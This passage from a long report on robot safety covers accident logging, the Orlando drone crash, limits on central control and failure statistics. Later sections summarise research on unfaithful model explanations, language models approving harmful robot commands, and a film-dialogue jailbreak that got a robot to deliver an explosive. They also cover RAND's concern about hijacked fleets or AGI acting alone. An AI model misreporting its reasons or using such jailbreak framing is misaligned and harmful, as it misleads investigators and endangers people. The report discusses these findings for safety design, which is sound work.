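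Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. The recorder stores three kinds of record. The first identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. The second gives the number of records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The third holds the robot's operating data, including commanded and actual joint positions, sensor readings, sound clips, camera frames, and a code for each decision with its reason.

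The only operating data this first draft requires are the robot's time and a checksum, so a recorder could comply without storing anything about what the robot did. The draft also has no dedicated field for limits in force or emergency stops, although manufacturers may add their own.

The checksum detects accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. The draft's sample data contain a date error that a simple automatic check would have caught. A summary record dated 20 April 2022 gives 1 May 2022 as the date of the newest entry.

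When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records. At 10,000 bytes a second, one gigabyte holds about 28 hours of records. A park that put its robot back on stage after an accident could erase the evidence within days, so the recorder should lock the records from around the time of any impact or emergency stop.

IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering body IEEE approved in 2021, covers transparency more broadly. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A spectator may need only a plain account of what a robot does, while an investigator needs its records. A buyer can use the standard to specify a level, and an assessor can check it, but the standard doesn't set a required level. A shopping centre that wanted useful logs would therefore have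 to ask for them in its rental contract.

### A staged accident and its investigators

RoboTIPS, a British research project on responsible robotics, tested the ethical black box by staging accidents with volunteers. One in July 2022 involved a care robot. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a later staged accident in detail.

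In February 2024, researchers staged a warehouse accident in which a volunteer played a worker called Paul. He wore a powered exoskeleton, a 6.2-kilogram frame that helps the arms to lift. In the scenario, Paul scuffled with his co-worker Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then kept lifting boxes alone, against his manager's advice, until one fell on his face. The researchers had secretly planned for a loss of power to the exoskeleton to cause the accident, and they disconnected the device at a safe moment.

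Two volunteer investigators, who knew only the type of robot involved, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and read the log. It held twelve values a second, covering the muscle sensors, the exoskeleton's decisions, and the position, torque and temperature of its elbows. When Paul fell, every value dropped to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the power had failed. Winfield and colleagues call this evidence unambiguous, but that is a little too strong, because a fault in the recorder or its Bluetooth link might also produce zeros. If the recorder had its own battery, investigators could distinguish a power failure from a recording fault.

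The investigators couldn't determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but an unplanned fault had stopped it from recording the muscle sensors, so the investigators had little confidence in Paul's innocence. The log also recorded so slowly that a shove could begin and end between two readings.

They recommended that an exoskeleton not freeze under load when its power fails, and that an alarm warn the wearer if the muscle sensors stop working. They also wanted a manager's instruction to stop work to be binding.

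This was a single trial, run by people who developed the recorder, and no second team investigated the same accident without the log. The trial shows that a log can help investigators find a hidden cause, but not how often it would.

### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, drones in a 500-drone show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, collided shortly after take-off. Dozens fell, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final report on 15 September 2026, according to FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026).

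Nobody from the NTSB travelled to the scene, according to its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, so the investigation depended heavily on records. Each drone stored its flight data on a memory card. The operator, Sky Elements, recovered about 42 of the affected drones, and their cards went to the NTSB's laboratory. Police recovered one more. Another five apparently sank in the lake, and their data were lost.

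The records and interviews revealed several errors. The first three come from the final report, as WDBO's *NTSB* (2026) summarises it, and the fourth from the preliminary report:

- The pilot set the centre of the show about 5 metres from the intended point and its heading about 7 degrees off. Together these moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators.
- When the crew adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.
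- Sky Elements had cut the buffer of its geofence, a virtual boundary, from 5 metres to 1 metre twelve days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still used 5. This reduced the safety area.
- The file with the final flight paths never reached the drones.

A seven-degree rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The wrong centre also made the software assign drones to the wrong paths, so some crossed as they took off.

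The log of the drone that hit the boy shows how much detail a small recorder can preserve. The drone climbed to about 138 feet (42 metres), hovered briefly, and descended after its sensors registered an impact. It reached 66 miles an hour (106 km/h) before it crossed the geofence, and its last recorded speed was about 45 (72 km/h), FOX 35 reports. The drone weighed about a kilogram, so its kinetic energy at that last speed was roughly 200 joules, a little less than a 35-kilogram humanoid releases when it falls over.

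#### Did people or software cause the accident?

The board found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to place the show's centre over the launch site. It also found that Sky Elements had no formal procedure for a second person to check critical settings. The pilot had flown about 300 shows in three years and later said that another five or ten minutes with the checklist might have prevented the accident. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, suspended a remote pilot's licence over safety violations at the show.

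Most of the errors were human, but the software didn't stop them. Five minutes before the show, some drones were still not accepting their launch data. After a restart, all but two drones showed green on all systems, and the crew removed those two. Green evidently meant only that a drone was ready to fly, whether or not it had the right flight plan.

An automatic check could have caught some of these mistakes. If each drone had reported a fingerprint of its settings, the control computer could have blocked the launch while any two fingerprints differed. That check would not have found the wrong centre and heading, because nearly all the drones shared them. Detecting this common-cause failure would have required an independent measurement of the launch site, or a second person checking the settings against a map.

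The pilot let the show continue after the collisions because pausing it and recovering drones in mid-air seemed more dangerous. The other drones landed safely. The logs can't prove that he was right, since they record only what happened, but engineers could use them to simulate a pause.

Sky Elements accepts the findings. It told FOX 35 that it now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists, independent checks of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings.

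It also matters who reads the log. In March 2025, one of 540 drones at a show in Durham, England, climbed out of its geofence to 196 metres. Its motors cut out automatically and it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the cleared area, according to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. The operator, the software developers and the manufacturer agreed that vibration had led to wrong position and altitude estimates, "possibly" because of a worn motor. All three had an interest in the conclusion, though they may well be right.

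### Why a complete log may not explain a decision

The Orlando errors were numbers that somebody had typed or failed to send, so investigators could compare them with the correct ones. A neural network's log may show that a camera image went in and an order to kick came out, but the step between consists of millions of multiplications, with no single number that investigators could check in the same way.

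*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that recording a robot's internal states would let an investigator learn "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. This is plausible for the programs the paper discusses, which reason through explicit ethical rules. If a rule forbids kicking when a person is within two metres, the log can show that the robot measured 2.1 metres, so the rule didn't apply. A network that has learned to kick from examples has no equivalent rule for an investigator to check.

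Investigators can still experiment with a network. For example, they can reproduce the mistake of the robot striker whose vision network labelled a photographer's bag as the ball, if they have the original image and the same version of the network. They can then change the bag's colour or hide its round pocket and see when the label changes. This shows which features mattered, but it requires the full image, because a summary that contains only "ball, 1.2 metres ahead" omits those features.

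Asking the robot for its reasons is less reliable. Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), arranged the worked examples in a test so that the right answer was always (A). The models leaned towards (A) in the next question but gave other reasons for choosing it. A robot that uses such a model to plan its movements might record a sensible reason that had little to do with its choice. Investigators should treat the recorded reason as one more output to test.

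The same limit applies to the G1 that fell and then hit a man in the nose. With a good log, investigators could confirm that nobody had commanded the blow and that a recovery program was moving the limbs. To find out why the program had learned to thrash, they would also need the maker's training records.

### What does the law require?

| Rule | What to record | How long to keep it | Applies from |
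|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Events that help to identify risks and monitor a high-risk system | At least six months | 2 August 2028 for AI in products |
| EU Machinery Regulation, safety software | Interventions, and versions uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation, self-evolving systems | Data on safety-related decisions | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
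| UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping | Switching on and off, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions and failures | National law decides; the oldest entries go first when storage is full | January 2021 |

The AI Act requires both the provider and the organisation that uses the system to keep the logs each controls. It doesn't set a recording rate, and the duty will apply only to robots whose AI counts as high-risk. The six-month retention period is also short. The injury to the girl at the Xiangyang museum drew wide attention only after nine months, and under a six-month rule the operator could have deleted the log by then.

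The Machinery Regulation's software log would help with a collision like Red 2's by showing which version of the safety software was installed. The regulation's one-year rule covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", and lawyers can argue over whether that includes a network that stopped learning before the robot was sold. Both kinds of record are kept only to show that the machine conforms, when a national authority makes a reasoned request for them. These rules give an injured spectator no right to see them.

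The UN regulation is meant to settle whether the driver or the car was in control. It requires protection against manipulation and data that survive a crash, but it allows a clock error of one second. That accuracy is enough to show who was driving, but the error would misplace a robot moving at 2 metres a second by 2 metres. Germany's road traffic law is a better model for how long to keep data. It generally requires data on who was driving to be deleted after six months, or after three years if there was an accident.

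### Privacy and trade secrets

A robot that records everything around it also records children, diners and private conversations, which is a strong objection to continuous video but a weaker one to the rest of the log. For most purposes the robot can store "person, 0.8 metres ahead" instead of a face. When investigators need the picture to check whether the robot misjudged the distance, it can keep a short encrypted clip from around each stop, with an outside body holding the key. Clips that nobody requests should be deleted after a fixed period.

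Staff have a privacy interest too. The log records every time a supervisor presses the stop button, and a manager could use it to find out who interrupts the show most often. Supervisors who knew this might hesitate to press the button, so organisers should agree in advance to use these entries only for safety.

Most fields in a decision log, such as times, speed limits and stop signals, would reveal little about a robot's design to competitors. Makers may object to sharing camera inputs and the network itself, which are more sensitive, but investigators can examine those in confidence and publish only what caused the accident.

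Too much secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the findings. After three failed flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, the FAA released the company's accident reports with most of the text blacked out, partly to protect confidential business information, according to ProPublica's *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*. The aerospace engineer Moriba Jah objected that nobody outside SpaceX and the FAA could tell whether the pattern of falling debris was improving. In Orlando, the boy's family has reached a proposed confidential settlement with the city and Sky Elements, and the public knows the causes mainly because an independent board published them.

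The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, gives injured people another way to get evidence. A court can order a maker to disclose relevant evidence while protecting its trade secrets. If the maker refuses, the court may presume that the product was defective.

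## Should one system be allowed to command all the robots?

The wrong centre point in Orlando shifted nearly all 500 drones because one computer had sent it to every one of them. If each system could command only a limited number of robots, one such mistake would move fewer machines. But the limit would also make it harder to keep robots on a shared stage out of each other's way, which a program that tracks all their positions can do well.

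### Three rules that are easily confused

People who object to "one AI in charge of everything" may want any of three rules:

- **No single controller for a place.** No one program, server or operator account may command every robot in, say, a shopping centre.
- **No single AI model inside a robot.** A language model may plan a robot waiter's errands, but something else must limit what the motors do.
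- **No shared system for commanding and stopping.** People must have a way to halt the robots that doesn't pass through the computer that tells them to move.

An organiser can follow one of these rules and break the others. For example, a hundred dancing robots may each have a separate stop button while one server controls their every step. Ten robots from ten companies have ten controllers, but each controller could be just a language model.

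| Rule | Status | What is still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No single controller for a place | Partly covered: humanoid football bans outside computers from directing play, and US law allows one small drone per pilot unless waived | The same program on every robot; one computer flying hundreds of drones under a waiver |
| No single AI model inside a robot | A proposal from researchers | A language model that commands the motors directly, if the robot meets the ordinary safety rules |
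| No shared system for commanding and stopping | Partly covered: humanoid footballers need their own stop button, and EU law will require mobile machines to carry out safety functions by themselves | A stop button that works through the robot's main program, in some contests |

None of these existing rules amounts to a general ban on one system commanding all the robots in a public place.

### What do competition rules allow?

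According to RoboCup, computers beside the field coordinate and control each team's wheeled robots in its Small Size League. One program may therefore command eleven robots. RoboCup's *Laws of the F180 League 2006* (2006), which use another name for the same league, already expressly allowed wireless links to computers off the field.

Each team has to write its own control program, so no program commands both teams, according to RoboCup Small Size League's *league software*. But both programs get the positions of the ball and the robots from the same vision server, and teams normally may not add their own cameras. If the server fails, up to 22 robots lose track of the ball at once. The league requires teams to cope with delays and occasional missed detections, but that would not help much if the server stayed down.

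Some automatic referees also publish a cleaned-up version of the positions, which teams without a good filter may use. A fault in that version could mislead both a team's robots and the software that judges them. An older page from the RoboCup Small Size League explains that the computers controlling the robots usually pass on the referee's commands too, so the league lets one system both command and stop the robots.

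In humanoid football, the RoboCup Humanoid League's *Laws of the Game* (2024) forbid teleoperation and a "remote brain of any kind". A team's computer may receive data from its robots through a cable but may not send anything to a robot in play. Substitute robots must face away from the field so that they can't pass on what they see. The robots may communicate with each other, but they must still be able to play when the wireless network is poor. Each robot must also have an emergency stop button that immediately stops all motion and ideally cuts the power to its motors.

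Under these rules, one robot could work out the tactics and send orders to its teammates, but a draft limit on messages would make it impractical for that robot to control their every movement. RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026) gives each team 12,000 messages per game, of at most 512 bytes each. A robot that sent each of four teammates 50 movement commands a second would use up the allowance in one minute, but it could send each of them a tactical order every few seconds for the whole match.

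These limits have more to do with research than safety. The RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League wants to develop human-like abilities, and human players don't rely on a computer beside the pitch. *RoboCup 2014 Humanoid League*, a history of the contest, reports that by 2004 all the robots played autonomously and did their processing on board. The RoboCup Middle Size League (2016), for larger wheeled robots, banned cameras that overlook the whole field and listed the ban among constraints that serve scientific progress or fair competition. The humanoid rules also help with safety, because the robots on the pitch don't receive orders from a team laptop that could crash or be taken over by an intruder.

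### One pilot for each drone

The American limit on operating several drones at once applies to people, not programs. Section 107.35 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) bars a person from flying, or serving as pilot in command or visual observer for, more than one small drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive this limit. A report by the company Tempest Droneworx, published by the FAA, describes swarms as a common way to operate several drones today.

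A similar rule for humanoids would make somebody responsible for watching each robot. It would not prevent a shared mistake, because ten operators could start ten robots that all ran the same faulty dance. The drone rule doesn't prevent one either when it is waived, as it was for the Orlando show, where a single pilot was in charge of all the drones.

### What does splitting the control achieve?

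Suppose a controller has a 1% chance of failing during a show, and a failure sends every robot it commands the wrong way. If one controller commands 100 robots, all 100 go the wrong way in 1% of shows.

Now suppose the organiser uses four controllers with 25 robots each. If their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail in the same show is 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. But the chance that at least one fails is

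1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

The organiser will therefore see failures almost four times as often, though each will usually involve only a quarter of the robots. The average number of robots that go wrong stays at one per show. Splitting control is worthwhile only if the harm grows faster than the number of stray robots. This is probably true near a crowd, because a few stewards might keep people away from 25 robots but not from 100.

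Real controllers are never fully independent. Engineers often use a simple model in which a fraction β of each controller's faults are shared and strike all the controllers at once. If p is the chance that one controller fails, the chance that all four fail is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)⁴.

With p at 1% and β at 5%, this comes to 0.05%, or one show in 2,000. That is 50,000 times the probability with independent controllers, and almost all of it comes from the shared faults.

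| Arrangement | All 100 robots go wrong | At least 25 go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One controller | 1% | 1% |
| Four independent controllers | 0.000001% | 3.9% |
| Four controllers, 5% of faults shared | 0.05% | 3.8% |
| Four controllers, 80% of faults shared | 0.8% | 1.6% |

When the controllers share most of their faults, the organiser pays for four of them and gets little more protection than from one.

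If four backup controllers can each run the whole show, one can crash without harm because another takes over. But each can also send a wrong command to all 100 robots. If every failure were a wrong command instead of a crash, and the robots obeyed commands from any of the four, the chance of a mass error would rise from 1% with one controller to 3.9%. Backups therefore suit a system that has to keep running, but separate groups are better when the main danger is a wrong movement.

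### Why are four copies of the same program not independent?

Copies of a program do the same thing when given the same input, including making the same mistakes. If a dance program crashes whenever the clock passes midnight, four copies of it will all crash at midnight. A loose cable or a flat battery usually affects only one copy, so running several copies protects a show against some hardware faults but hardly at all against bugs in the program.

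Robots running different programs share fewer faults than robots running the same one, but they may still depend on the same map, network and power supply. Two programmers can misread the same ambiguous instruction, and two neural networks trained on the same videos may both fail to recognise a child in a panda costume.

Robots that are controlled separately can still depend on the same hardware, as RoboCup's 2026 humanoid contest shows. The number of teams rose from four to 22, and many used the same robot, the Booster T1, according to UT Austin (2026), whose own team competed. That team's robots acted entirely on their own during games, using coordination the team had programmed beforehand. The contest therefore had no central controller, but if the T1 had had a weak knee joint, it would have affected many teams.

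Writing four programs also leaves less effort for testing each one. If reduced testing raised each program's failure rate from 1% to 3%, at least one of the four would fail in about 11% of shows. A small company may do better with one well-tested program and some cheaper precautions. It can give each group of robots its own password and radio channel. It can also install an update on a quarter of the robots and wait a day before updating the rest. A staggered update might have reduced the number of delivery robots that blocked a Chicago pavement after a deployment error.

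### The case for central command

Robots that decide for themselves can get stuck in ways that a central program would avoid. If four robots reach a crossing at the same moment and each gives way to the one on its right, none of them moves. A central program can set the order in which they cross. Before a dance by 100 robots, it can also check all 4,950 pairs for collisions.

Central command works less well at close range, because the central program's information is always slightly out of date. If two robots run towards each other at 2 metres a second each, and the program takes 0.2 seconds to receive their positions and reply, they are 0.8 metres closer by the time the reply arrives. It is therefore better for the central program to plan the routes and for each robot to do its own last-moment braking.

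Central command also makes responsibility clear. The American regulation *Remote pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot "directly responsible" for a small drone and gives them final authority over its operation. If four companies control robots in the same square and two companies' robots collide, each can blame the other. But one person can be responsible for the whole event without one program commanding all the robots, if that person has the power to stop every group and to exclude any of them beforehand.

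### The case against it

Apart from shared mistakes, the main danger of central command is that an intruder who breaks in controls every robot. Dividing the robots equally among four separate systems gives an intruder more ways in, but each leads to only a quarter of the robots. This protection disappears if one administrator's password opens all four. A security flaw can also affect many robots of the same make, no matter how many companies operate them.

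Central command can also arise without anybody planning it. Suppose 30 restaurants in a city rent dancing robots from the same firm. Each restaurant starts its own robot and considers itself the operator, but the firm can update all 30 from one account. An employee of the firm, or somebody who has stolen that employee's password, could start all the robots at once. A city that counted only the robots in each restaurant would miss this shared control.

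The firm has power over the city even if nobody hacks the system. It can see through the robots' cameras, withdraw them during a dispute over fees, or refuse the city's requests to change where they go. San Francisco was similarly dependent on Waymo during the power cut, when the city had no command of its own to move the company's cars out of the way. Competition between several suppliers would reduce that dependence but make it harder to coordinate the response to an emergency.

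### How much should one system command?

An organiser can keep most of the benefits of central planning without giving the planner full control. The central program could reserve floor space and send out a timetable, while each robot's safety controller blocks any command that exceeds the robot's speed limit or would move it into a space where it detects a person. A timetable error would then spoil the show, but it would not send robots into the audience as long as their sensors worked.

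The power to stop the robots should be more centralised than the power to command them, because a supervisor has to be able to halt every group. An intruder who captured only the stop channel could freeze the robots but couldn't make them kick. Freezing them all at once can still do harm, so the stop channel needs protection too.

The number of robots under one controller should depend on how many the staff could stop by hand if everything else failed. If five stewards need ten seconds each to reach and stop a robot, they can halt 15 in half a minute. Stopping 100 would take them more than three minutes. This test would allow a large group behind a strong barrier, where a three-minute delay does no harm to the audience, but only a few humanoids in a crowded shopping centre.

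### Can a group decide without a leader?

Robots without a central controller need some way of agreeing, even if some of them are faulty. A team led by Andreagiovanni Reina at the University of Konstanz in Germany borrowed a method from honeybees choosing a new nest, according to the Vietnamese outlet Kiến Thức. Bees that support one site send signals that inhibit the supporters of rival sites. The team compared two ways for a robot to react when it hears an opinion that contradicts its own:

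- **Direct switching:** the robot immediately adopts the other opinion.
- **Cross-inhibition:** the robot becomes uncommitted, and chooses again only after it has received more evidence.

When information was unreliable, robots that used cross-inhibition usually reached a clearer decision in less time. The advantage remained with more robots and with more than two options. Moderate noise sometimes improved the decision by keeping the group from settling too soon on a poor option.

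In a simplified example, 60 of 100 robots favour the left exit and 40 the right, and each robot hears one opinion from another robot chosen at random. A fifth of the messages are noise and name either exit with equal probability. The chance that a message favours the right exit is then 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.42.

With direct switching, about 25 robots switch away from the left exit and about 23 switch to it, so the majority shrinks from 60 to 58. After many rounds, the group will be close to an even split. With cross-inhibition, contrary messages only make robots uncommitted, which leaves about 35 for the left and 17 for the right. If the 48 uncommitted robots each adopt the next opinion they hear, the split becomes about 66 to 34. The majority grows because the larger side loses a smaller share of its supporters and then attracts more of the uncommitted robots.

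A hijacked robot that always signals for the right-hand exit is harder to overcome than random noise. If the exits are equally good and there is no noise, one such robot will eventually convert a whole group that uses direct switching, because it is the only member whose choice can't be changed. Cross-inhibition would slow this greatly, since a robot that the hijacked one made uncommitted would almost always get its next signal from the majority.

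A hijacked robot can also send different messages to different robots. Suppose robots A, B and C have to agree on an exit, and C sends "left" to A and "right" to B. When A and B compare the messages, A can't tell whether C sent conflicting messages or B is misreporting what C sent. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem. Without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to agree reliably when f of them may send false messages. A group with one such robot therefore needs at least four members, and a group with ten needs at least 31. If each robot signs its messages with a secret key, B can show A the signed message it received from C, and a smaller group is enough.

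Both methods assume that most of the robots are working correctly. A bad update that reaches all 100 breaks this assumption, so a group without a leader still needs protection against a single fault that affects many robots at once. Robots can also agree on an unsafe decision. If they all choose the left exit, they may walk into the people who are using it. Agreeing on an exit also takes several rounds of messages, and a process that slow can't prevent a kick. Leaderless groups make more sense for searching a disaster area, where people may be unable to direct each robot, than for a stage with a supervisor standing beside it.

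### Should a language model be a robot's only controller?

A robot can also have a single point of failure inside it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), King's College London and the University of Birmingham tested whether popular language models would approve harmful tasks for robots. According to CMU's account (Lindahl, 2025), the tests used everyday settings, such as helping somebody in a kitchen. The researchers requested the harmful tasks either openly or by implication, and based them on studies and FBI reports of abuse with technology, such as stalking with tracking tags.

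King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) reports that every language model tested approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved taking away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane, and several called it "acceptable" or "feasible" for a robot to brandish a kitchen knife at office workers. The researchers concluded that language models should not be the only systems controlling physical robots, especially in care, homes and industry. They also called for independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

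The knife result is harder to interpret than the wheelchair one, because "feasible" may only mean that a robot is physically able to do the task. The findings also concern what the models approved, not injuries by robots, and newer models may refuse more of the requests. The recommendation would still make sense if they did, because a robot whose language model refused 999 of 1,000 harmful orders would still need a limit on its force when it carried out the remaining one.

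In *Science Robotics*, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, CMU and Oxford recommend safety checks at several stages, so that one failure is less likely to compromise the whole robot. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) gives an example from their earlier work, in which instructions written as film dialogue led a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's safeguards.

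Several checks are safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If the language model approves 1% of harmful orders and a separate check misses a tenth of those, only 0.1% of harmful orders get through. But if the second check is to ask the same model whether its plan is safe, the film dialogue that fooled it the first time may well fool it again, and the figure would stay close to 1%.

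A simple safety controller is the best check on speed and force, because engineers can test it thoroughly and the wording of a command can't affect it. But it can't judge context. Penn Engineering quotes the senior author, George Pappas, on the difference between pouring hot water into a mug and onto somebody's hand. The arm may move at the same speed in both cases. A robot that carries hot soup therefore needs both a limit on its motors and a program that recognises hands, and that program should not depend on the language model that plans the errand.

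### RAND's case for restricting what robots can do

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, worry in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that an attacker could take over huge numbers of robots through one flaw that many of them share. Their main concern is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. An attacker with AGI, or an AGI acting on its own, might direct hijacked robots intelligently instead of just breaking them.

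Vermeer and colleagues argue that the abilities that make a robot useful also make it dangerous when somebody else controls it. A hijacked robot vacuum cleaner can do little harm, but a robot that moves easily, has skilful hands and carries a computer powerful enough to run AGI could do almost anything a person can. They therefore want designers to include only the features that a task requires, and regulators to demand a reason for each addition. A dancing robot, for example, would not need hands that can grip a knife.

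They also give examples of stricter policies that governments could consider:

- Ban AGI from the programs that control mobile robots, and use narrower AI for navigation and tasks.
- Ban AGI from writing or downloading such programs without direct human authorisation and supervision.
- Allow wireless commands only from authorised sources.
- Allow software updates only while the robot is at rest and wired to an authorised charging station.
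- Ban the civilian sale of armed robots that combine general abilities with AGI.

The update rule would prevent a robot from changing its program during a show. All the robots could still receive the same bad update overnight, so operators would have to stagger updates.

Another proposal would give authorised people encrypted wireless access to every robot, so that they could direct it away from hazards or take control if somebody hijacked it. That would have helped the firefighters in San Francisco. But if one authority held this access for all the robots in a city, it would be a prime target, because an attacker who broke in could control them all. Limiting the access to stopping a robot or sending it to a safe place would reduce the damage from a stolen key, as would using different keys for different fleets.

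Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that a ban costs money when it excludes useful robots, and that people have to agree the danger justifies the expense. They find few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that wouldn't harm economic competitiveness, so they prefer most limits to depend on the setting. A cleaning robot, for example, could work in an ordinary office but not in a military command centre. They also acknowledge that malicious builders would ignore a ban, that legitimate ones might design robots that met its wording but defeated its purpose, and that inspectors would struggle to check millions of machines.

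The paper's worst cases, such as coordinated attacks on fuel tanks and ports, are hypothetical scenarios, not forecasts based on past attacks. The paper gives no probability for them, so it can't show that a broad ban would do more good than harm. The case for minimal features is stronger because it doesn't depend on AGI. A weaker motor does less harm whether the wrong command comes from an attacker, a faulty update or a new employee. Inspectors can also measure a robot's grip strength or top speed, whereas people disagree about which programs count as AGI.

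## How can anyone tell whether these controls work?

An inspector can measure a robot's grip strength in a minute, but an off switch that works in one test may fail later. Engineers therefore calculate how often the safety circuit should fail, based on the known failure rates of its parts, and test the finished machine many times.

### How do engineers rate a safety circuit?

A dangerous failure stops a safety function from working. For example, a contactor that has welded shut can no longer cut the power. This can cause harm only if someone needs the stop before anyone has found the fault. Engineers therefore rate a circuit by its probability of dangerous failure per hour, or PFHD.

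ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, sorts safety functions into performance levels from a (the lowest) to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The two scales roughly correspond:

| Performance level | Nearest SIL | Dangerous failures per million hours | Expected in 2 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | 10 to 100 | 20 to 200 |
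| b | 1 | 3 to 10 | 6 to 20 |
| c | 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 6 |
| d | 2 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| e | 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.2 |

SIL 4 is stricter still, and machine builders don't normally use it.

The level a machine needs depends on how badly it could injure someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. A humanoid would need level e if it could seriously injure a child who is often within reach and has no time to move.

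To find the level that a circuit reaches, engineers look at four things:

- how the circuit is built, and in particular whether a second channel takes over if the first fails;
- the average time before a channel fails dangerously;
- the diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous failures that the circuit detects by itself;
- the precautions against common-cause failures.

In their study of the G1, Ding and colleagues cite the figures for a standard Siemens emergency stop. The button contributes 0.9 dangerous failures per billion hours, the safety controller 5.0 and the two contactors 1.45. A dangerous failure in any of the three can disable the stop, so the rates are added together. The total is about 7.35, or one dangerous failure in 136 million hours, which easily meets level e. A related standard, IEC 62061, gives 7.3 for the two contactors alone, five times the 1.45 used here,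 so these figures are careful estimates rather than measurements.

Nobody can complete this calculation for a humanoid, because the balancing program that replaces the contactors has no known failure rate. The calculation also covers only parts that fail at random. Programming errors aren't random, so the standards try to prevent them with rules for how engineers design and check software.

### What changes with a group?

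Suppose a stop circuit has a PFHD of 5 in 10 million, which is within level d. One robot that runs for 1,000 hours then has a 0.05% chance of a dangerous failure. But 2,000 such robots run for 2 million hours between them, and

2,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 1,

so their owners should expect one dangerous failure. The chance of at least one is about 63%. A restaurant with a single robot will probably never see a failure, while a firm that rents out 2,000 should plan for one.

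The number of humanoid robots is growing quickly. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that a Chinese official expected the country to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026. If each ran for 1,000 hours with the same circuit, about 50 would have a dangerous failure.

Frequent checks reduce the risk from each failure. If staff test the stop once every 1,000 hours, a broken circuit stays in use for 500 hours on average. If they test it before every four-hour show, the average falls to two hours.

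### What does a run of successful stops prove?

Since nobody can calculate how often a humanoid's balancing program will fail, testers have to stop the robot many times and count the failures. If a robot fails in a fraction p of its stops, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is about 5%. A robot that fails once in a hundred stops could therefore still pass all 300 trials, though it would need some luck. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound, and a quick way to find it is to divide three by the number of trials. The shortcut is slightly too high for short runs, so the table gives exact values:

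| Stops without a failure | The failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The second row applies to the twelve radio-loss trials in which the G1 stayed upright. Ding and colleagues plan 20 to 30 trials for each of eight scenarios, such as a button press while the robot walks. A robot that passes all 30 trials in one scenario could still fail one stop in ten.

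A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. If engineers change the balancing program to fix the fault, they should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

A failure rate of 1% is poor for a safety function. If staff stop the robot once an hour, that means 10,000 dangerous failures per million hours, 100 times the upper limit for level a. Testing alone can't realistically show that a robot reaches level d, because that would take 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one robot.

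### Which conditions should the trials cover?

Testing a robot's stop 300 times on a flat floor with a full battery gives little evidence about whether it can stop safely in the middle of a turn. Suppose a robot falls in 10% of stops made while turning with a nearly empty battery, but otherwise always stops safely. If it spends 1% of its working time in that situation, 300 trials at random moments have only about a one-in-four chance of revealing the problem. But the situation may be common at the end of a show, when the battery is low and the robot turns towards the exit, close to the front row.

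Testers should therefore run separate trials for the hardest conditions:

- **Falls.** The stop has to work while a robot is falling or getting up, and the robot must stay down afterwards.
- **Turns and single steps.** The protective distance must allow for the longer time that a robot needs to stop with one foot in the air, as Ding and colleagues point out.
- **Low batteries.** The voltage drops as a battery empties, so the motors may be too slow to catch the robot.
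- **Crowded radio bands.** Thousands of phones can delay or block the stop signal.

The RoboCup Rescue Robot League, a contest for robots that search damaged buildings, already gives teams extra points for operating their robots over a radio link that a box deliberately degrades. Under the league's rules, *2026 Championship, Icheon, South Korea* (2026), teams should prepare for a bandwidth of 5 megabits a second, 10% of messages lost and a delay of 0.1 seconds.

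Those settings would be a severe test for the touchline stop button described earlier, which sends a heartbeat every 0.1 seconds and brakes the robot after three misses in a row. If the box lost one heartbeat in ten at random, the robot would stop falsely about every two minutes. The extra delay would also let a robot walking at 1.5 metres a second travel another 15 centimetres after someone pressed the button.

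### A combined test for a group near people

Faults often happen together, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. No published protocol seems to test all the controls in a group of humanoids at once, so the one below is an illustration.

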